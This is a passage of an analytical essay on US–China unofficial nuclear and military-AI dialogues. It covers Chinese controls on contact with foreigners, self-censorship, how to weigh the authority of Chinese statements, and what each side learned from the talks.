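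Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international studies at Peking University, has complained about the system to China's top political advisory body, of which he is a member. In 2021 he wrote that some institutions required approval for any meeting with a foreigner, the presence of at least two Chinese colleagues, and a detailed written report afterwards. Some also barred staff from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*. The nuclear dialogues brought mostly the same people together about twice a year, so a scholar under that rule could not have met an American counterpart between sessions. Zhang treats Jia's examples as anecdotes that may not be typical.

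In a later proposal, translated by Wang in *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts*, Jia explains why approval is hard to get. Managers receive no praise for approving hundreds of successful trips but can be blamed for one mishap, so it is safer to approve fewer. Jia wrote that the restrictions also applied to retired officials. He asked for fewer limits on Track 2 exchanges, with simple registration for most scholars and strict approval only for those who hold leadership posts and often handle confidential information. Those are probably the people Americans most want to meet. Jia also wanted travelers instead of managers to be blamed for mishaps, which would make permission easier to get but speaking riskier.

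Jia found a fairly safe way to criticize the rules. He accepted that some limits were necessary but argued that the rules stop scholars from pursuing one of Xi's own goals, telling "China's story" abroad. *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* (Jia, 2021) makes much the same case and opens with one of Xi's sayings. Americans who wait for a Chinese delegate to reject a policy outright may therefore miss dissent that sounds like advice on carrying it out.

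### Secrecy laws and Party discipline

A speaker who has permission to attend a meeting may still not know what is safe to say there. China's state secrets law covers defense, diplomacy and major policy decisions. Since May 2024, a revised version has also protected "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked.

The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)*, in force since July 2023, is vaguer still. Under it, espionage can include illegally providing "documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security", even if they are not state secrets. *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023), a note to companies from the law firm Hogan Lovells, pointed out that the law left key terms undefined. Zhou's *Confusion over China's spy laws could be deterring foreign students* reports that Jia asked the government in 2024 for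 detailed rules because the lack of them was "leading to some confusion".

The word "illegally" gives participants in an approved dialogue some protection. But an engineer still has to guess whether an unclassified remark about how often a drone's software fails is "of concern to national security", so repeating what Beijing has already published is much safer.

Party members must also follow a 1981 code of conduct that forbids them to build personal relations with foreigners. Zhang points out that most academic exchanges of the past four decades could not have happened if officials had enforced it literally. The Party can still use the rule against anyone who falls out of favor. In 2014 the Party's discipline officials accused the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institution, of letting foreign powers infiltrate it ideologically.

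Zhang also found that Chinese institutions' main concern with social scientists is that they will contradict official accounts or damage China's image, while the main concern with natural scientists is that they will leak classified technology. Military AI raises both concerns, so political scientists and engineers in the same delegation may avoid different subjects.

It is very hard to measure how much Chinese experts hold back at these meetings. The American political scientists Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex published the best-known survey on the subject in 2020. It covered scholars who study China, mostly from abroad, and most of them called self-censorship a concern in their field. Scholars who live in China have more to lose, but the survey can't show how much more they censor themselves. A similar survey inside China could be unreliable, because people who are afraid to speak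 freely may also be afraid to tell a stranger so.

### What Americans hold back

Americans who have held security clearances must protect classified information for life. Export-control law can also limit what they say about unclassified technology. If an American engineer describes certain unpublished technical details of a weapon to a Chinese colleague in Bali, US law may treat the conversation as an export. Wheeler notes that counterintelligence and export-control rules can make it difficult for participants on both sides to keep up long professional relationships. The problem is greater with institutions such as the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on a US export blacklist since 2015. Zhu Qichao worked there when he took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

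Some former American officials are also careful about what they say because they hope for another senior government job. They may need Senate confirmation, and a senator could ask why they spoke so warmly to the PLA. Roberts reports that participants from both countries at a 2020 workshop on the nuclear dialogues mentioned professional and sometimes personal risks in taking part.

The American side of the nuclear dialogues also had a message to deliver. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, write that the organizers consulted US officials beforehand about "messaging priorities". Santoro, who helped organize the dialogues, and Gromoll, a retired State Department official, both took part in many of the meetings.

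American participants could go well beyond official policy. Washington never answered Beijing's question about mutual vulnerability, but some very senior Americans in the dialogue readily called it an "objective fact". They explained that it would be too damaging for any president to say so in front of Congress, the public and allies such as Japan.

### From talking points to open disagreement

The nuclear dialogues are the best available evidence on whether Chinese participants speak more freely as they get to know the Americans. Santoro and Gromoll recall that in the first years the Chinese arrived with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points", especially about Taiwan. After about three to five years of building confidence, the Chinese became more willing to say that Beijing was studying a question, or even that top leaders had debated it and reached a decision. From the late 2000s, members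 of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans.

The figure of three to five years is only a rough guide, since it is the impression of two Americans who valued the talks. But Wheeler also found that the Chinese were spending less time on what the American organizers called "boilerplate". Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese participant, agreed in the Roberts volume that conversation "grew smoother" and attributed this to almost the same people coming back each time.

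Fear of punishment was probably not the only reason the early talks were stiff. The Chinese may have relied on prepared statements partly because they were new to the subject. Roberts says that Chinese experts initially knew little of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, and that Americans recited familiar positions too. The two sides needed four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, and they looked alarmed when Americans talked about strengthening it.

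Blunt remarks were not always candid. PLA participants once dismissed American assurances about missile defense with the words "We are not idiots", but this matched Beijing's position. A remark that embarrasses the speaker's own government is better evidence of candor. By the mid-2010s, several Chinese participants were openly saying that they favored official nuclear talks, which Beijing was refusing, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

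The argument over China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first was a more dramatic sign of openness, because that promise is central to official policy. Roberts writes that the debate over the leadership's review of the promise "erupted in front of us in 2008". The options were to keep it, drop it or attach conditions. Some Chinese participants thought it would not hold in a war in which American conventional missiles were destroying China's nuclear forces. Some asked whether it applied to Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. They also disagreed about whether deterrence required being able to hit the United States with thousands of weapons, or only with enough that Americans could not be sure of stopping them all.

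It is hard to know how much courage the Chinese participants needed to disclose the debate over China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Doubts about the promise were already public, because Zhu Chenghu, a PLA general, had told foreign reporters in 2005 that China might respond to an American conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The participants also gave few details of the debate and reported that the leadership had decided to keep the promise. Describing a debate is safer once the leadership has settled it. Some caution remained when the CSIS group visited Beijing in 2012. One Chinese expert hinted that the promise might have conditions, while another advised the Americans not to press for clarity because they "may not like what they hear".

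Participants seem to have spoken more openly in Hawaii than in Beijing. An American report on the 2011 Honolulu round, which Wheeler quotes, describes far more discussion of China's internal deliberations than at any earlier meeting. Being far from home may have helped, but the participants in Hawaii were also somewhat less senior and included more academics, and the setting was less formal. An AI dialogue in Bali or Munich offers the same advantage of distance, but not necessarily those other conditions.

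The Chinese participants at first refused to put escalation and crisis management on the agenda. They remained more withdrawn on these subjects than on others, although small groups and exercises helped people speak more freely.

None of this settled Wheeler's doubt about whether the disagreements in the talks matched those inside the Chinese government. Two scholars might argue about an idea that no leader had considered, and say nothing about a dispute that was dividing the army. The Americans could compare what they heard with Chinese journals, but contributors to those journals had to be careful too. Open disagreement is therefore better evidence of how safe the speakers felt than of what Beijing was likely to do.

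Participants could also lose that sense of safety. In autumn 2019, after the last round of the nuclear dialogues, scholars and analysts from both countries met in Beijing for a Track 2 discussion. Although no officials took part, Santoro and Gromoll describe the Chinese participants' comments on American military activity in Asia as "concerted and coordinated". This was only one meeting, but it suggests that a poor political climate can make people cautious even when no official is in the room.

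### The "75% safety level" and other glimpses of the AI talks

Public accounts of the AI talks include very few remarks that sound unscripted. The most striking came in an argument over error rates that the unnamed former American official described to DefenseScoop. When the "Chinese official" proposed his 75 percent safety level, the Americans asked whether he was comfortable with a 25 percent risk of an accident. He asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?" The former official called the exchange "pretty contentious" but said twice that the man may have been joking.

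A government is unlikely to have written that line for him, so the story is some evidence that one Chinese participant once spoke off script. It provides almost no evidence about how many accidents the PLA would accept. The story comes from one anonymous American's memory, without a date or a Chinese account to compare it with. It is also unclear what "safety level" meant. A program that identifies 75 percent of targets correctly is very different from a weapon that causes an accident one time in four. If the man was joking, he may have been avoiding the question.

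Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the same series, said the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. For example, where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translated as "platform". In the early years of the nuclear talks, similar confusion over terms could easily look like evasion.

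Americans also bring prepared lines to the AI talks. Jacquelyn Schneider said that hypothetical crises get people off their scripts, and she did not limit the remark to the Chinese. But like Shanahan, she is a participant who thinks the talks are worthwhile, and no Chinese participant has publicly described anyone in the talks departing from the official position.

If members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in October 2019, took as long to speak more freely as participants in the nuclear dialogues did, they would have started to do so between late 2022 and late 2024. The pandemic may have delayed this. In the nuclear dialogues, people often clarified their remarks in quiet conversations outside the main sessions, which are much harder to have online.

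### Tighter controls under Xi

The nuclear timetable may also be out of date for political reasons. The Chinese participants gained confidence between 2004 and about 2009, when Hu Jintao led the Party. Xi took over in November 2012, and the travel limits, the webinar rules and the broader espionage and secrecy laws all came later. In 2023 he replaced the top two leaders of the PLA's missile force, whose officers had once presented papers to the Americans. *China's people-to-people exchanges will diminish* (2024) predicted that restrictions on Chinese contact with foreigners would probably not ease.

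However, participants in the nuclear talks still spoke openly after Xi took power. The complaint that Beijing was not listening came several years into his rule. At the online workshop in September 2020, when relations were already very poor, senior Chinese experts said that Beijing was newly willing to talk to Washington but that some opposition to talks continued. One said that think tanks in Beijing had been asked to suggest topics. This was all before the 2023 espionage law, so it can't show how people behave now, but it does show that people can speak fairly candidly under strict controls.

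The controls may affect who attends more than what they say. Members of the Tsinghua team have an approved reason to meet Americans, which gives them some protection that a scholar acting alone would lack. But managers who fear blame for a single mishap will tend to approve people who have never caused one. The Americans could then meet a relaxed, friendly delegation without realizing that more outspoken colleagues had not been approved to attend.

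Official policy on AI also has a much shorter history than policy on nuclear weapons. When the nuclear talks began in 2004, Beijing had been promising for 40 years not to use nuclear weapons first, and every Chinese participant knew the approved position. Beijing may not yet have one on many questions about military AI. Some experts will feel freer to speak as a result, while others will say less because they can't tell where the limits are.

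Participants have disagreed in print, at least slightly. In the 2026 essay collection by Xiao Qian and her colleagues, Qi Haotian was more hopeful than Sun Chenghao about military openness. Neither criticized Beijing, but both published under their own names three years after the new espionage law took effect.

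## What counts as a Chinese position

Suppose a Chinese professor tells an American delegation that the PLA will always keep a human in control of weapons that can kill. The Americans could understand this invented remark in five ways:

- As a personal opinion: the professor thinks the PLA should do this, or assumes that it does.
- As an institution's view: the professor's university, or a ministry it advises, takes this position, but other parts of the government may not.
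- As a trial balloon: someone in government knows about the idea and wants to see how Americans react before committing to it.
- As an instructed message: officials told the professor to say it, whether or not it is true.
- As settled policy: China's leaders have made the decision and the PLA has to carry it out.

More than one of these can be true at once. Officials could, for example, instruct the professor to describe a policy that really exists.

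Some statements in the nuclear dialogues are fairly easy to classify. Chinese participants who openly wanted official nuclear talks were not passing on Beijing's position. But Roberts reports that when missile defense became a political priority for the Chinese side in the later years, its talking points directly echoed Vladimir Putin's attacks on American defenses. Those talking points look more like an instructed message.

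Trial balloons are the hardest to identify because a government that floats one wants to be able to disown it. The only ones Roberts mentioned were American.

Outsiders can also easily mistake one institution's view for China's. Godwin and Miller write in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study for the US National Defense University, that many more Chinese agencies try to influence foreign policy than in Mao's time, and that PLA authors debate it in public. An officer at a dialogue may therefore be arguing for the army's position against a ministry's.

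One speaker can also switch between stating the official position and giving a personal opinion. Roberts says Chinese experts, like their American counterparts, sometimes struggled over how much to explain the "party line" and how much to give their own opinion. An American who missed the switch could report a personal opinion as Chinese policy.

### How analysts rank Chinese sources

Analysts of Chinese politics have long sorted public statements by who issued them. Michael Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, uses three groups. Authoritative sources, such as Foreign Ministry press conferences, explicitly represent the regime's views. Quasi-authoritative sources give an important organization's view indirectly, usually under a pen name in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. One such name, Zhong Sheng, sounds like "voice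 of the center" in Chinese. Non-authoritative sources include low-level commentary and signed articles by scholars.

Godwin and Miller divide the upper groups more finely, into three parallel ladders:

| Rank | Leaders | Government and Foreign Ministry | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Statement in the name of the Chinese government | Editorial |
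| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Third | Head of a Central Committee department, or a minister | Statement by the ministry's spokesperson | Observer article |
| Fourth | Provincial Party chief or governor | Comment at a ministry press briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

Military leaders have their own order, with the Central Military Commission and its chairman at the top.

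Godwin and Miller designed the ranking to interpret threats of war, and it works well on their main example. In 1978, China's complaints about clashes on the Vietnamese border began with protests by local officials and rose over several months to Foreign Ministry protests and *People's Daily* editorials. On December 25 an editorial warned Vietnam not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. China attacked the following February. Some of the military posts in the 2013 ranking no longer exist, but Miller later argued that the method's basic logic still held despite changes in Chinese media.

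Low-ranking sources can give a misleading impression of official policy. Swaine found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative Chinese comments on the Obama administration's announced shift of attention to Asia, and about 100 non-authoritative ones. The non-authoritative comments were more critical than the official ones, which were mostly mild. An American who heard only from Chinese scholars could have thought the government's public position was harsher than it was.

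Even a senior leader's statement can be false. In 2015 Xi pledged that China would not militarize the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. Satellite images soon showed that it was doing so, as The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* points out.

### Where remarks at unofficial talks belong

Swaine's groups and Godwin and Miller's ladders cover public statements, not closed meetings. But the Asan Forum classes conversations with Chinese academics and think-tank experts as non-authoritative, along with their books and articles. Almost everything Americans hear at a Track 2 meeting falls into this non-authoritative category.

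Serving officers are harder to classify. Godwin and Miller count what PLA leaders tell foreign guests as authoritative, according to the leader's rank. But an officer who attends a Track 1.5 meeting in a private capacity is not speaking for the PLA, so what the officer says there is non-authoritative, even if the officer knows the subject very well. The most authoritative statements Americans heard on their trips to the Beijing nuclear dialogue therefore probably came from the generals and the vice foreign minister whom their Chinese hosts arranged for them to meet, rather than from anyone speaking in the conference room.

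Some remarks get their authority from a document. For example, participants in the nuclear dialogues gave briefings on China's defense white papers. The Americans could check a Chinese participant's explanation of a white paper against the published text, but not the participant's further statements about what the PLA would do next.

The Asan Forum suggests that non-authoritative sources can still be useful on issues where the Party has not reached a verdict or is reconsidering one. Its example is a 2019 article by Da Wei, now the director of CISS. Da wrote that China was still in a "period of strategic opportunity", the Party's phrase for a stable international environment in which China can concentrate on development. The article was a clue that the Party might keep this judgment, but only its leaders could decide. The Asan Forum also warns that outsiders can struggle to tell a well-informed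 expert from one who merely publishes a lot.

A remark is more likely to reflect an official position if more senior people repeat it. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) applied this test to threats that Hu Xijin, then editor of the Global Times, made against Australia. Other government and media outlets did not amplify the threats, so RAND concluded that Hu was probably acting on his own initiative. The test works less well for a closed dialogue, since Beijing can't publicly repeat a private remark without drawing attention to it. American diplomats can still listen for the same point in official talks.

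### Weighing a statement

The rankings help identify who is speaking, but they do not show how much to believe a particular remark. To judge that, a listener can compare how likely the remark would be if the policy existed with how likely it would be if the policy did not exist. The remark is strong evidence of the policy only if it is much more likely in the first case.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Americans think there is a 50 percent chance that the PLA requires an officer to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon. A Chinese delegate then gives a routine assurance that humans remain in control. If the rule exists, the chance of hearing this assurance is 90 percent. If it doesn't, the chance is still 60 percent, because delegates like to reassure foreigners.

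In 100 such situations, 50 with the rule and 50 without it, the Americans would hear the assurance in 45 of those with the rule and 30 of those without it. The rule exists in 45 of those 75 cases, so hearing the assurance should raise their belief that the rule exists from 50 percent to 60 percent.

Suppose instead that they hear an unscripted admission over dinner, when an engineer complains that waiting for an officer's approval ruined a test. The chance of hearing this is only 0.3 even if the rule exists, and 0.05 if it does not. In the same 100 situations, they would hear 15 complaints where the rule exists and 2.5 where it does not. Their belief that the rule exists should rise to 15 divided by 17.5, or about 86 percent.

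This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the remark if the policy exists ÷ chance if it does not)*

The assurance multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the complaint by 6. The complaint is better evidence, even though the Americans were less likely to hear it, because a delegate who wasn't under such a rule would have little reason to make up a complaint about one.

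The result also depends on the Americans' starting belief. If they had begun at 20 percent, the assurance alone would have raised their belief to only 27 percent, and the complaint alone to 60 percent. Most people would keep quiet whether or not the rule existed, so hearing no complaint is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Silence would lower a starting belief of 50 percent to about 42 percent.

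Agreement among Chinese participants is weaker evidence when their delegation has coordinated. Suppose the Americans start at even odds that an assurance is true, and each independent statement of it multiplies those odds by 1.5. Five independent statements would raise their belief to 88 percent. But if all five participants are following one instruction, the Americans have heard only one statement, and their belief should stay at 60 percent. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues described holding coordination sessions, so counting how many of them agreed would have been a poor way to judge whether they were right.

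Intelligence services may also stage candid admissions. Alex Joske describes undercover officers who privately told foreigners that China would become a democracy. If the Americans thought this was possible and raised their estimate of the chance of a false complaint from 0.05 to 0.2, the complaint would raise their belief only to 60 percent, the same as the routine assurance.

Nobody can look up the right probabilities, and two experienced listeners could choose very different ones. Still, if they write their numbers down, they have to explain where they disagree.

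### A test from the nuclear dialogues

The nuclear dialogues provide a rare chance to compare what Chinese participants said with what China later did. After China's leaders reviewed nuclear policy in 2008, participants told the Americans that Party leaders had chosen to build better weapons rather than many more. Roberts reports that the Americans were told a large increase would be contrary to China's "peaceful rise", but he does not identify who told them. The Americans therefore heard about a leadership decision from a non-authoritative source.

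For about ten years, the statement was consistent with independent estimates, which put China's stockpile at about 240 warheads in 2011 and 290 in 2019. Then the build-up accelerated, and in 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new missile silos under construction.

By July 2026 China had about 600 warheads and was producing more, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Choi (2026) reports in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the number at 620. These estimates imply that the stockpile has slightly more than doubled since 2019. US government figures show it almost tripling because they start from a lower number.

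The Pentagon called China's recent military buildup "historic" in its December 2025 report on the country's military, according to Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. It estimated that the nuclear stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 and that production had slowed, but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000, China would have to add almost 400 warheads to the Stockholm institute's figure.

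The participants' statement stopped matching what China was building, possibly because they had deceived the Americans, did not know the real plan, or had described a policy that later changed.

If the Chinese participants were lying in 2008, China's leaders were probably already planning a large increase in nuclear weapons. Silos and warhead material take years to produce, so a slow start does not rule this out, but a delay of about ten years makes it less likely. The participants also told the Americans about an awkward argument over whether to keep the promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which would have been odd to volunteer if they only wanted to reassure them.

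Ignorance is more plausible for the later meetings. Roberts noticed that some of China's technical expertise seemed isolated in very narrow groups, so an arms control specialist might not have known what the missile force was planning. At the last round, in June 2019, some of the Chinese participants may have known nothing about the silos, while others may have known and kept quiet. In the later years, the Americans asked about the challenges of commanding nuclear-armed submarines and the air force's possible nuclear role, but learned little.

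A policy change best explains the gap between the 2008 statement and the later build-up. Roberts reports that Chinese experts increasingly described American behavior as offensive. By 2020, some Chinese academics and commentators were arguing for a much larger force, and Party leaders seemed to be considering ideas outside the traditional mainstream.

Hui Zhang offers a different version of this explanation in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). He argues that since the 1960s, China's leaders have sized their nuclear force according to which country they saw as the main adversary. In his account, the build-up applies an old strategy to a new adversary and keeps to the tradition of having only enough weapons to deter an attack. If he is right, the participants correctly described the leaders' thinking in 2008, and the same reasoning later led to a larger force.

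But Roberts says the Chinese participants were already focused almost entirely on the United States in the first years of the dialogues, so the identity of the adversary can't by itself explain the timing. Something else must have changed, such as how hostile China's leaders thought Washington was or how well they thought American missile defenses would work.

The Americans heard that China would *first* improve the quality of its weapons, which did not rule out building many more later. Listeners who took the statement as a promise about future numbers read more into it than the words supported.

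Li Bin wrote in 2020 that China had no plan for nuclear parity with the United States. The build-up has not disproved this, because even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be far fewer than the American stockpile. Li was evidently writing about numbers, but Roberts reports Chinese participants saying that the PLA's official military dictionary defines parity as a situation in which each side is vulnerable to the other, regardless of numbers. A Chinese officer using that definition could say that China wanted parity without meaning that it planned to match the American arsenal.

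The 2008 statement was therefore fairly good evidence of what China's leaders had decided that year, but poor evidence of how many warheads they would want in 2026. Official documents have the same limitation. According to The Asan Forum, hardly anyone in 1975 could have predicted China's goals in 1985.

### Who can speak for China on military AI

Xi can speak for the whole system, because he leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission. The clearest Chinese positions on AI and weapons have come from his meetings with American presidents. One is the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons that he endorsed with Biden. Another comes from the Chinese government's account of his September 2026 meeting with Trump, which says that AI "must be kept under human control", as quoted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

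Both statements rank at the top of Godwin and Miller's table, but they are very general and don't specify whether a person has to approve each attack or only be able to stop it. China's 2021 position paper on military AI is also general. The part Lonergan quotes warns of miscalculation, escalation and damage to strategic stability.

Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed on military AI in November 2026 is much weaker evidence of China's position than a matching sentence in an official Chinese text would be. Godwin and Miller advise caution about Chinese leaders' remarks that reach the public through foreign media, because Beijing has not checked the wording. A summary by an American cabinet secretary warrants at least as much caution.

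Below Xi, authority is less clear. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks and can set out general principles, but it can't direct the PLA and has little technical capacity, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The defense ministry's spokespeople present the PLA's position to the public, but the Central Military Commission commands the forces.

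Since 2018, "rapid response groups" in the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission have looked for commercial breakthroughs and connected them with military users. People who work at the Science and Technology Commission probably know more than most diplomats about what AI the PLA wants, but none of the twelve Chinese participants publicly named in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was listed as working there.

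Purges have made it even harder to know who can speak for the PLA. In January 2026 Beijing removed two of its most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. The China Leadership Monitor describes this as the peak, if not the end, of a purge that began in mid-2023. In March the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, who led the Science and Technology Commission from 2016 to 2021, from its list of members. A retired officer's account of what the PLA's leaders think may therefore reflect the views of leaders who have since been removed.

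Washington has a similar problem with civilian AI. Asia Society argues that neither government has a single institution that can test advanced AI models and also has the authority to act on the results. A Chinese participant who asks for the American position on AI safety may therefore get different answers from the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency.

### What civilian scholars know

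Some of the university scholars on the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are probably good guides to China's diplomacy on AI. Asia Society reports that the Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan is founding dean and Fu Ying is honorary dean. If either of them explains why Beijing prefers a particular phrase in a UN document, the Americans have good reason to listen, because people at the institute may have advised on it.

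Chinese participants may not know how the PLA tests a drone or what its officers do when a program recommends a target. The rapid response groups bring civilian technology to the military, but a computer scientist whose work these groups pass on might never learn how the PLA used it, especially if the details are secret. Political scientists are even further from such work, unless they have military contacts.

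Zhu Qichao, who worked at a PLA university, was better placed to know about PLA practice. But people in his position are also more likely to know secrets and have more to lose by revealing them, so they may be the least able to talk about it.

If a scholar has no way of finding out whether the PLA has a rule, and would be equally likely to say it does in either case, the assurance should not change a listener's mind, even if the scholar is completely honest. Listeners can ask whether the assurance rests on a published regulation, a conversation with an officer, or a general belief that any sensible army would have such a rule.

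Outsiders can't tell whether the "Chinese official" who proposed a 75 percent safety level was stating a Chinese position. Unless the number appears in a Chinese document, it is safer to treat it as one man's remark.

### The status of a joint text

A text that both delegations publish together does not bind the Chinese government. It is in some ways better evidence of a Chinese position than a remark over dinner, because the Chinese authors have had time to choose their words and have put their names or their institution's name on it. Articles by individual scholars carry less authority than those a Party or government body approves, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), and adding American coauthors does not change that.

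A joint text can show what Chinese institutions are willing to be associated with in public. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that non-authoritative media help outsiders to see "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". The same reasoning applies to a joint paper. If a center at Tsinghua publishes a proposal and leaves it online, the authors probably did not expect it to offend Beijing, but this does not mean that the government supports it.

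A joint study from 2012 shows that such a text may commit Beijing to little. It came out of work in the nuclear dialogues on building confidence between the two militaries, and its publishers included the well-connected China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Yet the Party later rejected its experts' advice to begin official nuclear talks.

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms compares official definitions and includes experts' own comments on them. The definitions have whatever authority the original documents had, but the comments do not. The proper source for China's official definition of an AI term is therefore the Chinese government document, not the glossary.

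## Who learns more from the talks

According to Santoro and Gromoll, China received more information than the United States did in the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear dialogues, but the information the Americans received was more significant. American nuclear policy is largely public, so most of what the Americans explained was already in print. China publishes very little about its nuclear forces, so even a short remark from a Chinese officer could be new.

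Wheeler's 2014 study and the 2020 volume edited by Roberts are broadly consistent with this assessment. All three assessments come from people or institutions with some connection to the talks.

### The three assessments

Wheeler covered the first 15 rounds and asked only what unofficial talks could teach Washington about China's nuclear forces. He relied on the meeting reports and on comments from American participants. He found the talks' contribution "modest and slow", building up over many meetings, but wanted them to continue. His employer, IDA, had helped organize the early Beijing rounds. Linton Brooks, an active participant, and Christopher Twomey, who cowrote reports on the Hawaii rounds, commented on his draft.

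Santoro and Gromoll had more at stake. Santoro co-organized the dialogue for Pacific Forum, and the Pentagon agency that funded the dialogue also sponsored their review. They worked mainly from the meeting reports, several of which Santoro had written or cowritten, and from their own conversations with participants. Pacific Forum and its partners share their verdict that the talks were a "win-win."

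Roberts attended most of the meetings, briefly helped organize them, and drew on the same kind of reports and on private notes. He judges that the dialogues succeeded beyond expectations but leaves open whether the two sides benefited equally. Some American experts think China gained more, partly because it learned to criticize US policy more effectively.

These three favorable verdicts are weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, because all the authors used the organizers' reports, and Santoro and Gromoll also cite Wheeler's study. But the authors also describe the failures in detail, which makes their conclusions easier to believe. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had received the organizers' reports for years when it decided to stop paying for the talks.

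The Chinese side has not published a comparable assessment of what Beijing learned. In the Roberts volume, Yao Yunzhu calls the dialogues a valuable learning experience, but she does not describe how China's government used the lessons.

### Why China heard more

Chinese participants could prepare by reading American laws, budgets and policy reviews, which sometimes let them challenge what the Americans told them. For example, the Americans said that "conventional prompt global strike", a plan for fast, long-range non-nuclear weapons, was meant for countries like North Korea. Wheeler reports that the Chinese pointed to a US law ordering a study of whether American forces could threaten China's military tunnels, including with conventional weapons.

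The Chinese participants still gained something from hearing published policy explained. They could ask what a phrase meant and see which questions made the Americans uncomfortable. On missile defense, Santoro and Gromoll describe "more of a US monologue than a dialogue". The Chinese pressed American presenters for technical details but mainly described their own program as a way to keep up with the technology.

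The dialogue also gave Beijing information it had declined to receive in official briefings. In the 2010s Beijing objected to THAAD, an American missile-defense system for South Korea, because it feared the system's radar could help detect Chinese missile launches. The Chinese government turned down an official technical briefing, but Chinese participants later heard a briefing at the unofficial talks, where they asked whether the radar could quickly turn in another direction and how many batteries South Korea needed. Beijing had also declined an official briefing on the 2010 US nuclear policy review. Santoro and Gromoll thought Beijing was confident of getting the information elsewhere.

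China may have gained expertise as well as facts from the dialogues. Roberts reports that by 2020, many young people and new institutions in China had taken up nuclear strategy, while the number of American specialists had not grown. Chinese participants told the 2020 workshop that their leaders benefited from having experts who could make sense of American policy. The dialogues don't explain all of this growth in expertise, because China was expanding its research on many subjects in those years.

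### What the Americans learned

The best example of a rare and specific gain concerns the SM-3, an interceptor that US Navy ships fire at ballistic missiles. Americans thought of it mainly as protection for allies and forces overseas. In 2011, Chinese participants gave formal presentations arguing that in some circumstances, sea-based interceptors could threaten China's deterrent as much as the ground-based ones in the United States. They were particularly worried that ships carrying advanced SM-3s near the American mainland might stop the few Chinese missiles that had survived an American first strike.

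The Navy did not expect to station ships there routinely. Wheeler reports that most Americans had not appreciated the concern until they heard these presentations, and American experts considered the scenario extremely unlikely. But in November 2020, a US destroyer northeast of Hawaii used an advanced SM-3 to destroy a mock intercontinental missile in a test. The test showed that the Chinese had identified a real technical possibility, though one success does not prove that the Navy could stop a Chinese attack.

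The Americans also learned why their assurances about missile defense were not working. US officials kept saying that the defenses could not stop a large Chinese attack, but Chinese experts replied that China planned only a small retaliatory attack, which even a limited defense might stop.

Some discoveries helped both countries. Chinese participants once argued that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because US forces depend on satellites and would have to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could, in some circumstances, even lead to a nuclear response. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese seemed incredulous. It is hard to say which side gained more, since the Americans learned of a dangerous idea and the Chinese learned of a risk they had apparently underestimated. Both countries would be safer if the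 warning reached Chinese commanders.

The United States may have received better information from the talks than China did but made less use of it. Roberts found that Washington did not adapt its policy to what the talks revealed, including why its assurances failed. Wheeler found no good system for building on past discussions or turning even modest ideas into government action. Lewis Dunn, the former arms control official, similarly complains in the Roberts volume that participants kept returning to old issues instead of carrying insights from one meeting to the next.

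### Questions that stayed unanswered

American participants told Wheeler that the Chinese avoided operational questions and avoided explaining the purpose of their own missile defenses. The Americans did not learn how many weapons China had or planned to build. One Chinese participant compared requests for such information to a houseguest asking to see the bedroom and then looking in the closets. Wheeler wrote that the Chinese can conceal what they choose to.

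At least once, an American question may have helped China more than the answer helped the United States. China based some nuclear and conventional missiles together, which could lead an enemy to attack nuclear weapons by mistake. When the Americans raised this danger, Roberts reports, the Chinese said the American concern made them more confident in the arrangement. They presumably thought that an enemy unsure which missiles were nuclear would hesitate to attack any of them, and they learned from the warning that the arrangement was having an effect.

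### The missile force comes and goes

Officers from the PLA's missile force (the Second Artillery until 2015, now the Rocket Force) were among the Chinese participants best placed to answer such questions. None attended the first few rounds, but from about 2009 they gradually moved from the back row to the conference table, where some presented papers. The first officers were retired, and active-duty officers joined them in later rounds.

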